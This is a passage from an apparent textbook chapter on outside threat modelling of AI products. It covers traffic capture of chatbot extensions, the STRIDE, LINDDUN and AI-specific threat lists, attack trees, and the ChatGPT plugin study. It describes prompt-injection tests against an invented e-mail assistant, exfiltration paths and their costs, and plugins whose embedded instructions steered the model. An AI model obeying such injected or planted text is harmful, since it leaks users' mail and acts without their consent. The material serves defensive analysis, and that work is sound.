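With traffic analysis, an analyst can observe a data flow rather than infer it, at least as far as the provider's servers. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, studied ten browser extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. They installed a proxy on their own laptop and made the browser trust it so they could read the encrypted traffic in both directions. They then used each extension on 20 websites, half of them private, such as a health portal and an e-mail account.

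Nine of the ten extensions sent the user's query to the extension maker's own server. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent it straight to chatgpt.com through the user's linked account. The requests also named the model the user had chosen, and the researchers found several system prompts in the traffic. If an extension sends the system prompt, at least part of the orchestrator runs on the user's machine, where most analysts wouldn't draw it. The memory may be there too. Harpa kept the whole chat history in the browser's storage and sent it with every new query.

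The captures also showed that Merlin collected what people typed into web forms, including a social security number on a tax site, and sent users' raw queries to Google Analytics.

The proxy sat between the laptop and the Internet, so Vekaria and colleagues could not see what the servers did next. They infer that the nine servers passed the query on to a model company. This is very plausible, but the onward flow should still be graded "inferred". The extension supplies the model's name in a request, so the name doesn't prove which model answered. The researchers also acknowledge that a server may retain data after the user deletes it in the browser. Sometimes a reply does reveal work on the server. When Perplexity's extension summarised a page, it sent only the page's address, and the reply contained the location of an uploaded file. The researchers inferred from this that the server had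 fetched the page itself.

The address that receives a chatbot's data may not identify the company that ends up with it. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, captured the traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. They classified recipients by domain name, with corrections for domains that clearly belonged to the chatbot's owner. But ChatGPT's requests to an address on chatgpt.com included fields related to Datadog and Statsig, two analytics services. The chatgpt.com server might forward these data to other companies or process them itself, and the traffic would look the same from the user's side. An analyst can grade the flow to chatgpt.com as observed, and any flow beyond it only as a hypothesis.

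### Software on the user's device

Some components run on hardware that the analyst owns. SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024, checks images for nudity and other sensitive content. Google Messages uses it to decide whether to blur a picture. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) examined version 1.0.757930370 on a Pixel 6 running Android 15. Among the service's files they found a complete neural network in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models that run on phones.

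The researchers learned much of the design from the file. The model takes one image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels and returns four numbers. Its layers include the shortcut connections typical of ResNet, a family of image classifiers. A sigmoid function maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. This suggests that the model gives an image four separate scores rather than choosing one of four categories. When the researchers tested the model, explicit images raised some scores above 0.5 and harmless ones did not.

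In a diagram of Google Messages, the classifier would be a process on the phone with the grade "observed", since the evidence for it is much stronger than for the e-mail assistant's content filter. Its location also moves a trust boundary, because the classifier can check a picture without sending it to a server. Other conclusions remain inferences. Guyomard and colleagues deduce the training objective from the form of the output, which is four numbers with no labels to show what each one stands for. The findings also apply to only one version of the service, which Google can update.

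Finding no model file in an app would be weaker evidence than finding one. Guyomard and colleagues explain that an app can load a model straight into memory from the network, or store it only in encrypted form, and a search of the installed files would then miss it. The large models behind most chat products run on servers, so an analyst who examines the client software learns mostly about the edge of the system.

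The scripts in a web page are client software too. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) visited 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 with a modified browser that logs what every script does. They had already seen from captured traffic that data left the page, and they used the logs to trace each flow to the user's action and to the way the script obtained the text. They found that 21 sites sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts.

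Trackers routinely read a page's title, which on a news site is a headline. Many chatbots put a summary of the user's question in the title, so the tracker collects that too. Bekos and colleagues describe the capture as inadvertent. If they are right, even the developer's own design documents might not show this data flow, but an outsider with a browser could find it and add it to a diagram of the system.

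A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the outside addresses with which the page may exchange data. The policy at You.com referred to 66 third-party domains. Bekos and colleagues note that an entry authorises a third party but does not show that it collects anything. An analyst can use such a list to decide which data flows to look for, but should not draw a flow for every domain listed.

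### Designs that behave alike

Two designs are indistinguishable to an outside analyst if every test the analyst can run would give each possible result with the same probability under both. In practice, it is often hard to know whether two designs are indistinguishable or whether the analyst has not yet thought of the right test.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, worked through this problem for caches behind resellers. They used two accounts, A and B, and the number of cached tokens reported with each response. Each trial consisted of four requests with a long random text P and an unrelated text P′:

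| Request | Shared cache | Separate caches | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends P | Some | 0 | 0 |
| A repeats P | Some | Some | 0 |
| B sends P′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who made only the first two requests would see the same zeros in the last two columns. The zero on B's first request may mean that the reseller keeps customers' caches separate, or it may mean that the cache never formed, the entry expired or the second request took another route. The third request distinguishes separate caches from a cache that never formed. Even with these controls, Sun and colleagues could not classify many of the services they tested. Of the 28 popular OpenRouter models they listed in the summer of 2026, they found sharing between accounts for 12 and a negative result for one. The tests were inconclusive for 11, and four remained untested.

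A positive result also has more than one possible explanation. The reseller may use one set of credentials for everybody, or the model provider may share a single cache among all its customers. To distinguish between these, the researchers repeated the test on one OpenRouter route with separate provider credentials for each account. Sharing occurred in five of five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of five with separate ones, which is evidence against a provider-wide cache on that route. They caution that switching credentials may also change capacity and scheduling, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

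The researchers could go further with five open-source gateways, the kind of software resellers run, because they could read the code and record what left each gateway. In one gateway, customers shared a cache when their requests went through one adapter but not when they went through another. An outside tester might have tried only the first adapter and concluded that customers shared a cache throughout the product. Outside tests show what happened on a particular route at the time of the test.

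Some parts can't be detected by any outside test. Suppose the provider of the e-mail assistant copies its logs every night to a backup in another country. The copying doesn't change an answer, delay a response or send anything to the user's phone. Outside tests may also fail to show how many employees can read the logs, or that the provider keeps them for a year instead of the 30 days stated in its privacy policy. The analyst can only grade these parts from documents or leave them as assumptions. They still belong in the threat model, because a thief could steal the backup or a court could order its disclosure even if outsiders can't detect it.

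## Enumerating threats part by part with STRIDE and LINDDUN

Once the diagram is drawn, the analyst checks each part against a fixed list of threat types to see which apply. Hernan and colleagues warn that without such a list, a threat model covers only what its authors know and remember at the time. Outsiders can use the same lists as developers, since STRIDE and LINDDUN are public, but must apply them to a diagram in which some parts are guesses.

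### The six STRIDE types

Each STRIDE threat type is the failure of a property that people expect of a secure system. The table's definitions follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen), and the properties come from Hernan and colleagues. The examples are invented threats to the e-mail assistant.

| Type | What happens | Property that fails | Example |
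|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes for another | Authentication | A message with a forged address convinces the assistant that the user's manager wrote it |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without the right to | Integrity | A stranger plants a false fact in the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | Non-repudiation | The user denies having cancelled a meeting, and nobody can show who gave the order |
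| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | Confidentiality | The assistant quotes a private message in a reply to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use a resource | Availability | A sender's enormous attachments use up the user's monthly allowance |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally withholds | Authorisation | A stranger's message makes the assistant send mail in the user's name |

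The last example is a prompt injection, but it would also fit other categories. The stranger's text tampers with the model's input and also passes for an instruction from the user. Hernan and colleagues had a similar case in their sales database, where an attacker who deletes a salesperson from a list both tampers with data and denies that person a service. They called it tampering and advised readers not to worry too much about the terms. This is good advice for finding threats, since a threat in the wrong category is still on the list. The category matters more when the team looks for a remedy, because it identifies the property that needs protection.

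### Which types apply to which part

Microsoft's teams began by considering every STRIDE threat type for every component. They later noticed that some types apply only to certain kinds of element, and called the resulting procedure "STRIDE per element".

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | | 2 |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | 3 |
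| Data store | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | 3 |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* gives some of the reasons. A data store only holds data and runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate privileges there. An external entity may be a person, whom others can impersonate and who can deny an action, but tampering with a person makes little sense as a software threat. The one exception to the table is that analysts also consider repudiation for data stores that hold logs, because an attacker might flood or delete a log to hide what happened.

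The table concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack suggests that other organisations might extend it, for example with "information disclosure by external entity" to cover some privacy problems. In the e-mail assistant, the calendar service is an external entity, so the standard table prompts the analyst to ask whether someone could impersonate the service and whether it could deny having taken an action. The added entry would also prompt the analyst to ask whether the service might sell the user's appointments.

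The number of questions the table assigns to a part also depends on who runs it. If another company hosts the model, the analyst could reasonably draw it as an external entity instead of a process, which would reduce the questions about it from six to two. That might suit a developer who has no control over the supplier's software, but an outside analyst who wants to know what could happen to users should keep all six.

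### Counting the questions

The e-mail assistant's diagram has three external entities, four processes, three data stores and ten flows, so the number of questions is

3 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 10 × 3 = 69

The extra question about the provider's logs would make it 70.

This is a count of things to check, many of which will turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* gives an example where a tiny diagram yields at least 18 threats, and describes many or most of them as not meaningful. For instance, it doesn't matter whether one caller impersonates another if the component serves every caller alike. At Microsoft, the whole development team helped sort the threats because its members understood their feature best. Outside analysts have to do this without the team, and Hernan and colleagues caution that the further analysts are from the customer, the less they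 know about which risks the customer would tolerate.

Each question takes the evidence grade of the part of the diagram it concerns. Of the 69 questions, 24 (about a third) concern parts the analyst has observed, 12 concern documented parts, 24 concern inferred parts and 9 concern assumed parts.

Now suppose that another analyst never noticed the identical refusals and never opened the privacy policy. This analyst would draw neither the content filter nor the provider's logs. The filter accounts for six questions and the logs for three. The flow to the logs goes too, and the two flows on either side of the filter become one flow from the orchestrator to the model, which removes another six questions in all. (The model's output keeps its own arrow, as in the full diagram, because untrusted text goes in on one arrow and requests for action come out on the other.) That leaves

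69 − 6 − 3 − 2 × 3 = 54

The analyst loses 15 questions, or 22% of the list, including whether anyone can get past the filter and whether the logs expose private mail. A reader who checked the shorter list against the table would find nothing missing, because every part on the diagram has its full set of questions.

An invented part, by contrast, lengthens the list. Borrowing a security agent from a reference architecture, with one flow in and one flow out, adds 12 questions about something that may not exist. These errors can also cancel out. Two analysts could each ask 69 questions about quite different diagrams, so the total is a poor measure of either diagram's quality.

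An outsider's list of threats is longer than an insider's because the outsider can't see some of the system's protections. In the procedure that Scandariato and colleagues describe, analysts write down their security assumptions while drawing the diagram, then use them to decide which threats apply. Their example is the threat that someone will intercept a connection and pose as each side to the other. In their threat tree, this threat applies only where the channel has its own security, such as encryption, and analysts should otherwise discard it. The students in their study could base their assumptions on a document of about 50 pages about the system, and they still overlooked many threats. An outsider can examine the encryption between the phone and the provider's server, but not the connection between the orchestrator and the logs, and so has to keep both the threats that apply if that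 connection is secured and those that apply if it isn't.

Microsoft calls the threats to a design permanent, meaning that the list of threats changes only if the design does. Unlike a developer, an outside analyst may not know when the design changes, so the analyst's list needs the same dates as the diagram.

### Three questions worked through

The first threat is tampering with the assistant's memory, an observed data store. The analyst tests whether somebody without an account can change what the assistant remembers about the user. The analyst sends the test account a message from the second address, giving an invented telephone number as the user's new one, then asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail and opens the settings page that lists remembered facts. If the number is there, the analyst has demonstrated an attack and can report that in version 4.2, on that date, an outside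 sender could write to the memory when the user asked for a summary. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the memory may hold facts that the settings page doesn't list.

The second question is about elevation of privilege at the orchestrator, an inferred process. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, but the orchestrator has, so the analyst asks whether a stranger can get the orchestrator to do it. On 3 September the analyst sent three messages that told the assistant to reply to the second address. Suppose that the assistant summarised all three and sent nothing. If each attempt independently had a probability p of succeeding, three failures in a row would have a probability of

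(1 − p)³

which is below 5% only if p is above about 0.63. Three failures are therefore quite compatible with an attack that works half the time. The analyst would need 59 failures in a row to rule out, by the same standard, a success rate above 5%, and then only for messages like those in the test. A cleverer message might do better. The fair entry is "not seen in three attempts", with the text of the messages attached, and the threat stays on the list.

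The third question, about repudiation, also concerns the orchestrator. A meeting has disappeared from the calendar, and the user denies cancelling it. The user may have forgotten, a stranger's message may have contained the instruction, or the model may have made a mistake. Finding out would require a record linking the cancellation to the text that led to it. The calendar service shows that the assistant made the change but not why, and the app has no activity page. The privacy policy mentions "records of requests", which could mean what users type, the orchestrator's requests to other services, or both. The assistant would behave the same whichever the provider kept, so outside tests cannot show which it is. The analyst can write only a conditional finding: if the logs do not keep the text behind each action, nobody can establish who ordered it.

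The second and third questions concern the same part, with the same evidence grade, but the analyst can make progress on only one of them. The analyst therefore can't use a part's grade to grade the answers about it. Each question needs its own entry, recording that the analyst demonstrated the threat, tried a stated number of times without success, reached a conditional finding, or could not answer.

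### Versions of STRIDE for AI

Several researchers consider STRIDE's six threat types too general for AI and have adapted them. Their methods differ in how much the analyst must know.

Mauri and Damiani published a version called STRIDE-AI in 2021. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The analyst lists the AI assets at each stage of a model's life, from data collection through training to deployment, then considers how each asset might fail and derives threats from the security properties that the failure would violate. An outsider can fill in the deployment stage, at least in outline. The earlier stages need facts about the training data and process, which an outsider has only where the developer has published them. For the e-mail assistant, whose developer hasn't even named the model, the analyst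 could fill in the data collection and training stages only with generic assets and threats.

A different method with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), maps each STRIDE type to one failure of AI systems. Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model, tampering becomes poisoning of data or models, and repudiation becomes the loss of the record that connects an output with its source. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, the reconstruction of training data by repeated queries. Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety training. These mappings are useful additions to the original STRIDE types but poor replacements for them, because they leave out other failures. For example, if the e-mail assistant forwards a private message to a stranger, it discloses information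 without any model inversion.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also ask the analyst to mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the data flows, but they give no rule for placing them. They seem to mean boundaries that hold only when the model behaves as intended. In the e-mail assistant, one such boundary would separate the user's instructions from a stranger's text. An outsider can estimate how often this separation fails by testing it repeatedly, which is easier than locating an ordinary network boundary.

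They tried the method in what they call a black-box assessment of a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read its customers' e-mail. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from the retrieved documents and enclosed the e-mails in labels marking them as data, the rate fell to 15%. An outsider with permission could have measured the 80% rate on a running product, but only somebody able to change the product's prompt and input handling could have made the repairs and measured the 15% rate. The result comes from a single chatbot in a sandbox, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

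*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new type covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, poisoning of an agent's context or memory, and subversion of its reasoning. *ASTRIDE* also automates the search for threats by having several models that can read images list threats from an architecture diagram, then having another language model combine the lists.

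The only system-specific input ASTRIDE needs is a diagram, so an outsider could use it without asking the developer anything. But its image-reading models were trained on diagrams whose parts and threats were given as fact, and ASTRIDE has no way to record how strong the evidence for each part is. An assumed memory store would therefore get the same warnings as an observed one. ASTRIDE's accuracy is also uncertain. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the models on about 1,200 synthetic records. They present training curves, which they acknowledge suggest some overfitting, and examples in which the models named more threats after training than before. They call the platform accurate but don't report rates of correct or missed threats.

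Whether prompt injection needs its own letter depends partly on what the letters are for. The original six stand for effects, such as disclosure or loss of service, while A stands for a group of causes, so a single attack on the e-mail assistant could count as both A and E. But an analyst who isn't thinking about prompt injection may read "elevation of privilege" and think only of passwords and administrator accounts. An extra letter is an easy way to remind them, and mixing causes with effects does little harm.

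### Three methods on one firm's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues offer some evidence on how much the choice of list matters. In June 2025 they searched for threat modelling methods suited to generative AI, reduced 337 candidate papers to eight, and chose three methods to apply to the same system:

- The AIaaS framework (2024), by Gülen and colleagues, gives STRIDE-based lists of threats for data, models, environments and processes.
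- ADMIn (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, works from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI (2024), by von der Assen and colleagues, adds AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. Its software draws threats from public catalogues of attacks on AI.

The system belonged to a small or medium-sized firm. It reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, partly with language models running on Microsoft Azure. The diagram had 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Plain STRIDE would give 166 questions about it (2 × 2 + 10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3), but the researchers limited the analysis to the four processes they treated as using generative AI and the flows into and out of them.

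They measured coverage against the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in products built on large language models. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the list.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
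| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means the method produced at least one threat in the category. This is an easy standard to meet, yet no method covered five of the nine applicable categories. The STRIDE-based AIaaS framework was the only one to miss prompt injection, although a prompt injection can fall under several STRIDE types. This is a reason to name the attack explicitly, as ASTRIDE does.

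Unlike outside analysts, the researchers worked with the firm that supplied the case. They kept its development team informed at each step, and the team reviewed the results. Five rows still stayed empty because the methods' lists had no suitable entries or gave too little help in finding such threats. All three methods used essentially the same diagram, so the differences between the columns come mostly from the lists. An outsider can use the best list available, or add OWASP's ten categories to STRIDE. The study doesn't show how many threats an outsider would miss by drawing a poorer diagram, because the researchers never varied the diagram's quality.

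An outsider could at least partly investigate four of the five empty categories in the e-mail assistant. Excessive agency means that a system can do more than its task requires, and a user can see whether the assistant sends mail without asking. A user can also check the assistant's answers against the mailbox for misinformation, try to extract the system prompt, and see whether the app runs or displays unsafe content the model has written. The fifth category, supply chain vulnerabilities, is much harder to investigate because the model's supplier may be unknown.

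Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on seven dimensions using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, had the highest average on every dimension. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve how people work with the system. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that insiders who know their own code well can still need an outside list of threats.

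ADMIn scored lower than the others on finding threats relevant to the system. The researchers say this is because one of its three main subjects, attacks on models, had little relevance to a firm that buys its models as a service. The firm was an outsider to the model, and had some of the same trouble that outside analysts have with a method written for people who train their own models.

The survey is too small to rank the methods. Its participants all came from one team and had read a report on the results without applying the methods, so the ratings are first impressions. The researchers matched each threat to an OWASP category by judgement and left out doubtful matches, which may have made the coverage look slightly worse than it was.

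### LINDDUN

LINDDUN applies the same approach to privacy. It has seven threat types, and its public knowledge base divides each into narrower "characteristics" with examples. The definitions below follow *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026), and the examples are again about the e-mail assistant.

| Type | Meaning | Example | What a user could find out |
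|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Combining data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The provider combines mail and appointments to infer an illness | Little, unless the assistant reveals the inference |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | An employee works out who is behind an anonymous address | Almost nothing |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to a person | Logs prove that the user asked about redundancy pay | That records exist, if the policy mentions them |
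| Detecting | Deducing a person's involvement by observation | A stranger learns that a person's mail was in the training data | Almost nothing |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The app uploads the whole mailbox to answer one question | What leaves the device, but not what the server keeps |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Failing to inform people or to give them control | No setting stops the provider from training on the user's mail | Most of it, from the screens and settings |
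| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The provider keeps logs longer than its policy allows | Visible breaches only |

Non-repudiation is a desirable property in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN, so the remedy for a STRIDE threat sometimes creates a LINDDUN threat. The record that would have explained the cancelled meeting could also expose what the user asked the assistant in confidence. Liao and colleagues found a similar threat in a human resources chatbot, whose stored voice recordings and session identifiers could prevent employees from denying that they had made sensitive requests.

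Liao and colleagues extended LINDDUN for generative AI in 2026. They surveyed research on privacy attacks, analysed the human resources chatbot and found 127 threats in it, and used this work to add characteristics to three of the seven threat types. Under data disclosure, for instance, they added the fabrication of personal data. Under unawareness, they added interference with personal decisions, such as when a chatbot echoes a user's biases or pushes the user towards a drastic choice.

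They then applied the extended version to an assistant made of several AI agents, which books travel, orders food and writes messages on the user's behalf. They found 98 threats. Nine rested on the new characteristics, and the other 89 fitted characteristics that LINDDUN already had. The researchers had left out interactions unrelated to generative AI, such as telemetry, so threats from ordinary software don't explain the small share of new ones. The result suggests that an analyst who knows only the older LINDDUN could still recognise most of the threats. It doesn't prove that the extension is complete, because members of the same team built it, applied it and found that it needed no further characteristics. Industry practitioners reviewed both lists of threats.

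Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) argue in *PriMod4AI* that the original LINDDUN doesn't cover attacks on trained models, such as membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a person's data was in the training set. Liao and colleagues place the same attack under LINDDUN's detecting type. Both positions are defensible, because the type fits the attack, but an analyst unfamiliar with machine learning wouldn't learn from it that the attack exists. Savaliya and colleagues therefore add a second catalogue, of attacks on models. Their method uses a language model to search for threats and needs the source, destination, data type, sensitivity and life-cycle stage of every data flow, which they take from system documentation. An outsider could fill in most of these fields for the flow from the user to the app, but would have to guess several for the flow from the orchestrator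 to the logs.

### Whether users are better placed to find privacy threats

Outsiders might be expected to do better with privacy than with security, because users know what they typed, which parts of it are sensitive and what the provider told them, but normally cannot see a flaw in the provider's access controls.

LINDDUN's "unawareness and unintervenability" threat type concerns what people can learn and control, so a missing explanation or deletion button is direct evidence of the threat. Liao and colleagues mention UsersFirst, a framework that focuses on such problems in user interfaces. An analyst can find nearly everything needed for this work on the screen. Users can also recognise false statements about themselves that a developer reading the same output would take for fact.

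The expectation doesn't hold for most of the other types. Linking, identifying and detecting depend on what others do with the data, usually on the provider's side. Liao and colleagues, analysing attacks on models, note that users can't observe whether their data has been used in training.

The method's structure adds to the difficulty. Liao and colleagues used LINDDUN PRO, a variant that examines the interactions between parts. Asking about each of the seven threat types for each of the e-mail assistant's ten flows would produce 70 questions. The analyst has observed both ends of only two flows, so only 14 questions (20%) would concern a fully observed interaction. The share for STRIDE, which also asks about the elements, was 35%. By this rough measure, an outsider has less direct evidence for privacy threats than for security threats.

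A user can also easily investigate some security questions. The planted telephone number and the attempts to make the assistant send mail were both security tests, and the analyst ran them with an ordinary account and a second address. They were possible because the result would appear in the memory settings or the mailbox, where a user could see it.

Users can also have a good view of the product without knowing what to look for. Liao and colleagues observe that many users treat these systems like people, tell them too much and don't understand how they work. An outside analyst with an account has the same view and can add technical knowledge.

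Non-users whose data the system handles are even worse off. An outside sender's messages may contain a home address or a medical complaint, and the assistant may summarise them, remember them and pass them to a model supplier. The sender has no settings page, has not agreed to a privacy policy, and sees at most a reply, which may not mention that software wrote it. To cover the sender's position, an analyst has to go through the seven LINDDUN threat types again from the sender's side, because a test account shows only what the provider tells its customers, not what it tells the people who write to them.

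## Starting from attackers, goals and losses

An analyst who applies STRIDE or LINDDUN to a diagram considers only the parts it shows. Other methods start with what an attacker wants, or with the harm that people need the product to avoid, and work back to possible causes. An analyst who asks how a stranger could read the user's mail has to ask where copies of the mail exist, and may then think of a search index or a backup that the diagram omits. These methods also require facts about the system, but fewer at the start.

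### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it underneath. Each way can become a smaller goal with branches of its own. The attacker needs only one branch of an OR node but every branch of an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or arranging for somebody to install the safe badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the thief both to listen and to get the owner to say the combination aloud.

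The analyst gives a value to each leaf, meaning a node with nothing beneath it, and calculates the rest from the bottom up. When the values are costs to the attacker, the rules are:

cost of an OR node = the lowest cost among its branches

cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

The rules are different for other kinds of value. If the analyst marks each leaf only as possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when any of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only when all of them are. If the analyst gives each leaf a probability of success, the probability for an AND node is the product of its branches' probabilities, if the steps are independent.

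### A tree for the e-mail assistant

Suppose the goal is to read the user's mail. The costs below are invented and stand for days of an attacker's work.

- Read the user's mail (OR)
  - Take over the user's account: 8
  - Get the mail through the assistant (AND)
    - Put a message in the mailbox: 1
    - Get the assistant to act on the message's text: 2
    - Get the data out: 1 if there is an open way out, 20 if it is blocked

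With an open way out, the second branch costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is less than taking over the account. With a blocked one it costs 1 + 2 + 20 = 23, so the attacker would take over the account for 8. If x is the cost of getting the data out, the cost of the goal is

min(8, 3 + x)

which lies between 4 and 8 for any x from 1 to 20. The analyst doesn't need to know x exactly, because once it exceeds 5 the account is the cheaper target.

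The outgoing path is therefore the unknown to test first, because whether it is open could change the cost of the goal by 4. By comparison, if getting the assistant to act on the text cost 4 instead of 2, the goal would cost 2 more with an open path and the same with a blocked one. Marking the leaves "possible" and "impossible" would have hidden these differences, since the goal is possible either way.

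The tree also shows why the earlier test was inconclusive. When three messages failed to make the assistant write to a second address, it may have ignored the instructions, or it may have followed them and met a block on outgoing mail. These are separate leaves of the tree. To test the outgoing path alone, the analyst can act as the user and ask the assistant to send a harmless message to the second address, then see whether the app asks for confirmation. If it sends the message without asking, this way out is probably open, although the developer may have set stricter rules for instructions that arrive by mail. If it asks, the analyst still has to check the other ways out, such as the text of a meeting invitation, because the attacker needs only one.

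All the costs depend on who the attacker is. Schneier advises combining the tree with what the analyst knows about attackers' skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. A former partner who remembers the password might take over the account at a cost of 1. That would be the cheapest attack whether or not the assistant could leak anything, and a better filter on incoming mail would not help that user.

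Schneier suggests giving the finished tree to someone else to extend, perhaps several times over some months, and admits that the analyst may still forget an attack. Because an OR node takes the lowest value, a forgotten alternative, such as stealing a backup, can only make the true cost lower than the calculated one. The true cost can only be higher if the analyst forgot a step that an attack also requires, such as getting past a hidden filter. An outside analyst has likely missed some of both, so the true cost could be below 4 or above 8, but the range is still useful for deciding what to investigate next.

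### The ChatGPT plugin study

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) used attack trees to analyse ChatGPT plugins from outside. Plugins let the model call other companies' services, for example to search for flights. OpenAI introduced them in March 2023 and withdrew them about a year later, so the results are out of date, but the approach is still a good one for analysts without source code.

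Outsiders could download two files for each plugin, a manifest and an API specification. The manifest described the plugin separately for users and for the model, and linked to the privacy policy and the API specification. The specification listed the requests the plugin's server would accept and the data to send with each. ChatGPT relied on these descriptions to decide when to call a plugin and what to send it. The researchers could read the instructions that connected the model to the plugin, but the program behind them stayed on the developer's server.

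They first listed what each of three parties (the plugins, the users and the platform) could do. They then collected known attacks on the web, mobile phones and smart devices, kept those that fitted the parties' capabilities, and used attack trees to look for new ones. They assumed that the parties didn't trust each other and that an outside attacker could take over any of them. They grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal and the pair of parties involved, and the three authors revised this taxonomy over two months. It resembles the upper part of a set of attack trees, with several alternative methods under most goals, but it doesn't assign costs to the methods.

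To test the taxonomy against existing products, the researchers examined 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read the manifests and specifications by hand and noted what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it required a linked account. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the taxonomy when they found a new kind of attack or learned that an imagined one was not feasible. The analysis ended on 31 July.

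The table gives the number of plugins that showed the capability for each goal. The rows may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| | Harvest the user's data | 35 |
| | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Refuse service to the user | 2 |
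| | Make the plugin unavailable (user as attacker) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the platform or a session on it | 6 |
| | Divert prompts meant for a plugin (platform as attacker) | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Take prompts meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Take all prompts on a topic | 14 |
| | Influence the prompts another plugin receives | 2 |

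The researchers counted no plugins for four other goals in the taxonomy: helping partner plugins, refusing service to the platform, and, with the platform as the attacker, stealing a plugin's data or overloading its server. All but the refusal of service could happen between companies' servers, where a user sees at most the final answer. The zero counts may reflect the researchers' limited view more than the companies' behaviour.

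Some of the findings came directly from the files. The travel company Expedia wrote in its plugin's description for the model that ChatGPT should always use the plugin for travel questions. The researchers installed it alongside two other travel plugins and asked about travel, and ChatGPT sent the request to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. Another plugin, AMZPRO, included an instruction to reply only in English. When it was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered a non-English question in English and kept to English for the rest of the session.

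Other findings required using the plugins. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into PDF files, stated in its privacy policy that it collected no personal information. When the researchers exported a conversation that contained login details, ChatGPT sent those details to the plugin's server. They could not tell whether the developer kept them.

### Potential and demonstrated attacks

Iqbal and colleagues aimed to show the potential for a broad range of attacks rather than demonstrate that a select few were feasible. They mounted no attacks, and studied what the plugins could do if their developers were hostile. They note that the capabilities might come from bugs, careless practice or the design of the platform. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which did not consider them a security risk to the platform.

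The difference is clearest with duplicate plugins. The researchers found two copies of a plugin called Upskillr in the store, with the same files but different developers. A copy like that could receive data meant for the original, but the researchers found no evidence of an attack. The apparent copy's server didn't respond when they tried it, and they couldn't tell whether its developer meant any harm.

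The researchers decided against publishing a malicious plugin to test whether OpenAI's reviewers would accept it, because real users might have been harmed despite precautions. The taxonomy is broad, but its counts therefore depend on the researchers' judgement of what each plugin made possible. The 37 plugins under "manipulate the user" are worth examining, but 37 is not a count of plugins that manipulated anyone.

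### After plugins

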